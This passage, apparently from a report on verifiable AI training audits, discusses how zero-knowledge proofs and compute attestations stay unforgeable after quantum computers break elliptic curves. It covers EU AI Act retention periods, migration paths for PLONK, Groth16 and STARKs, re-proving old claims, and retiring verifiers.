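With a reliable timestamp on every proof, L drops out and the condition becomes M < Q. The auditor only has to retire the old verifier before the break. The deadline is still late 2029 to late 2031, which is within the range of forecasts, so a project that has only vulnerable proofs should start migrating now.

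In a one-off check, a trainer gives an auditor a proof that its model passed a test, the auditor checks it the same afternoon, and the trainer releases the model, so L is one day. A pairing-based proof on a sound curve would be acceptable here, because a quantum computer that arrives in 2033 can't undo a decision made correctly in 2027. But if someone harmed by the model later sues and the auditor has to show that the check took place, the proof becomes a long-term record. A timestamp at release takes almost no effort and covers that possibility.

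A compute attestation usually has to last longer. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories to the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for the same period. This documentation includes the compute used for training. Neither text requires a cryptographic proof, but a proof meant to support the compute figure should stay unforgeable for as long as the figure is kept, which is until January 2037 for a model released in January 2027.

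A treaty may have no end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and a similar agreement on AI might still refer to its members' first declarations decades later. No value of Q is large enough to cover an agreement with no end date. Governments are also among the most likely to have a capable quantum computer first, and they have good reasons to keep it secret. A treaty should therefore use hash-based proofs from the start and re-sign its timestamps whenever an older method starts to look weak.

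If a trainer fine-tunes an old model in 2036 and continues a curve-based compute counter from 2027, the new proof is only as trustworthy as the curve. The trainer should instead start a new counter in a hash-based system and record the old total as a separate claim with its own timestamp.

### Which systems can change their commitments

How much work a migration takes depends on where a system uses elliptic curves. Renz sorts systems by whether designers can replace the vulnerable part without changing the rest:

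| System | Effect of a quantum computer | What migration requires |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK with KZG | Its commitments fail, but they are a separate part | Replace KZG with FRI, STIR or WHIR and keep the constraints |
| Groth16 | The verification equation itself fails | A different proof system |
| Halo 2, Bulletproofs | Commitments fail, and the proof's logic depends on adding them | A redesign |
| STARKs | Security margins shrink | Longer hashes and more queries |

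Even the PLONK migration involves a new prover, proof format, verifier and audit. But the trainer can keep its description of the training step, which may be the hardest part to write and check.

Designers could probably switch zkDL and VeriLoRA to hash-based commitments and keep most of each design, since both rely on sumcheck. Nova would need a redesign, because its merges depend on adding commitments.

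The three to five years are Renz's own estimate for blockchains, where thousands of independent users may have to agree on an upgrade. In 2026, Zcash completed an emergency upgrade in about two months but kept the same proof system. A single auditor that only has to install new software could upgrade much faster, especially if it switches to an existing STARK. Verifiers built into chips or blockchain contracts could take longer, and some may be impossible to upgrade.

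### Re-proving old claims

A trainer that didn't timestamp a proof before the break may still be able to make a new one afterward. It needs the original data, the random seed, the training program and enough checkpoints to repeat the steps in question. It must also have published hash commitments to the run before the break, so that it can't substitute a different run.

The 100 checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight model mentioned earlier take up about 38 terabytes. Storing them for ten years at 2 cents per gigabyte per month costs about $91,000, not counting the training data. Unless provers have become faster, proving the steps again costs about as much as it did the first time, which was an estimated $326,000 for the sampled audit of a frontier run.

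The trainer may also have gone bankrupt by then, or a court may have ordered it to delete some of the data. A trainer with something to hide can also claim that a disk failed. The auditor should therefore decide in advance what happens when a trainer can't re-prove a claim. The safest rule is that the claim lapses, because under any other rule a trainer could benefit from losing the evidence.

If the original proof was a wrapped STARK, the trainer can avoid all of this by keeping the inner STARK, as long as it doesn't use elliptic curves.

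### Running two verifiers and retiring one

Renz recommends a transition period in which the old and new verifiers run side by side. Both proofs must refer to the same public statement. For a training audit, this means the same data and weight hashes, compute limit and training program. Otherwise a trainer could prove one run to the old verifier and a different run to the new one.

The auditor's acceptance rule matters as much as the verifiers. Accepting either proof is safe only until the weaker system is broken, whereas requiring both means a forger has to break both systems. The EU's roadmap similarly bars high-risk uses from relying on vulnerable public-key methods alone after 2030, as PQShield's *EU PQC Workstream publishes 'A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap'* reports. Requiring both proofs would take much more computation if the trainer had to prove its run twice, but a trainer with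 a wrapped STARK has already made both.

The auditor should announce the old verifier's retirement date at the start, because people tend to keep old security software running. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2026) notes that outdated measures often stay in use for decades. NIST began phasing out the hash function SHA-1 for signatures in 2011, but some systems still supported it years after researchers published a collision in 2017. Web browsers forced most websites to drop SHA-1 by rejecting certificates that used it. A regulator could similarly refuse new pairing-based proofs after a certain date.

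For proofs already on file, *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* recommends deciding before the migration whether a proof that was valid when issued stays valid or must also pass the current verifier. If every old proof stays valid, a forger can backdate a new one, but requiring every proof to pass the current verifier would deprive honest trainers of evidence they can't recreate. An auditor can avoid both problems by accepting an old proof only if its hash appears in a trusted record from before the retirement date and that date came before anyone could plausibly have broken the curve.
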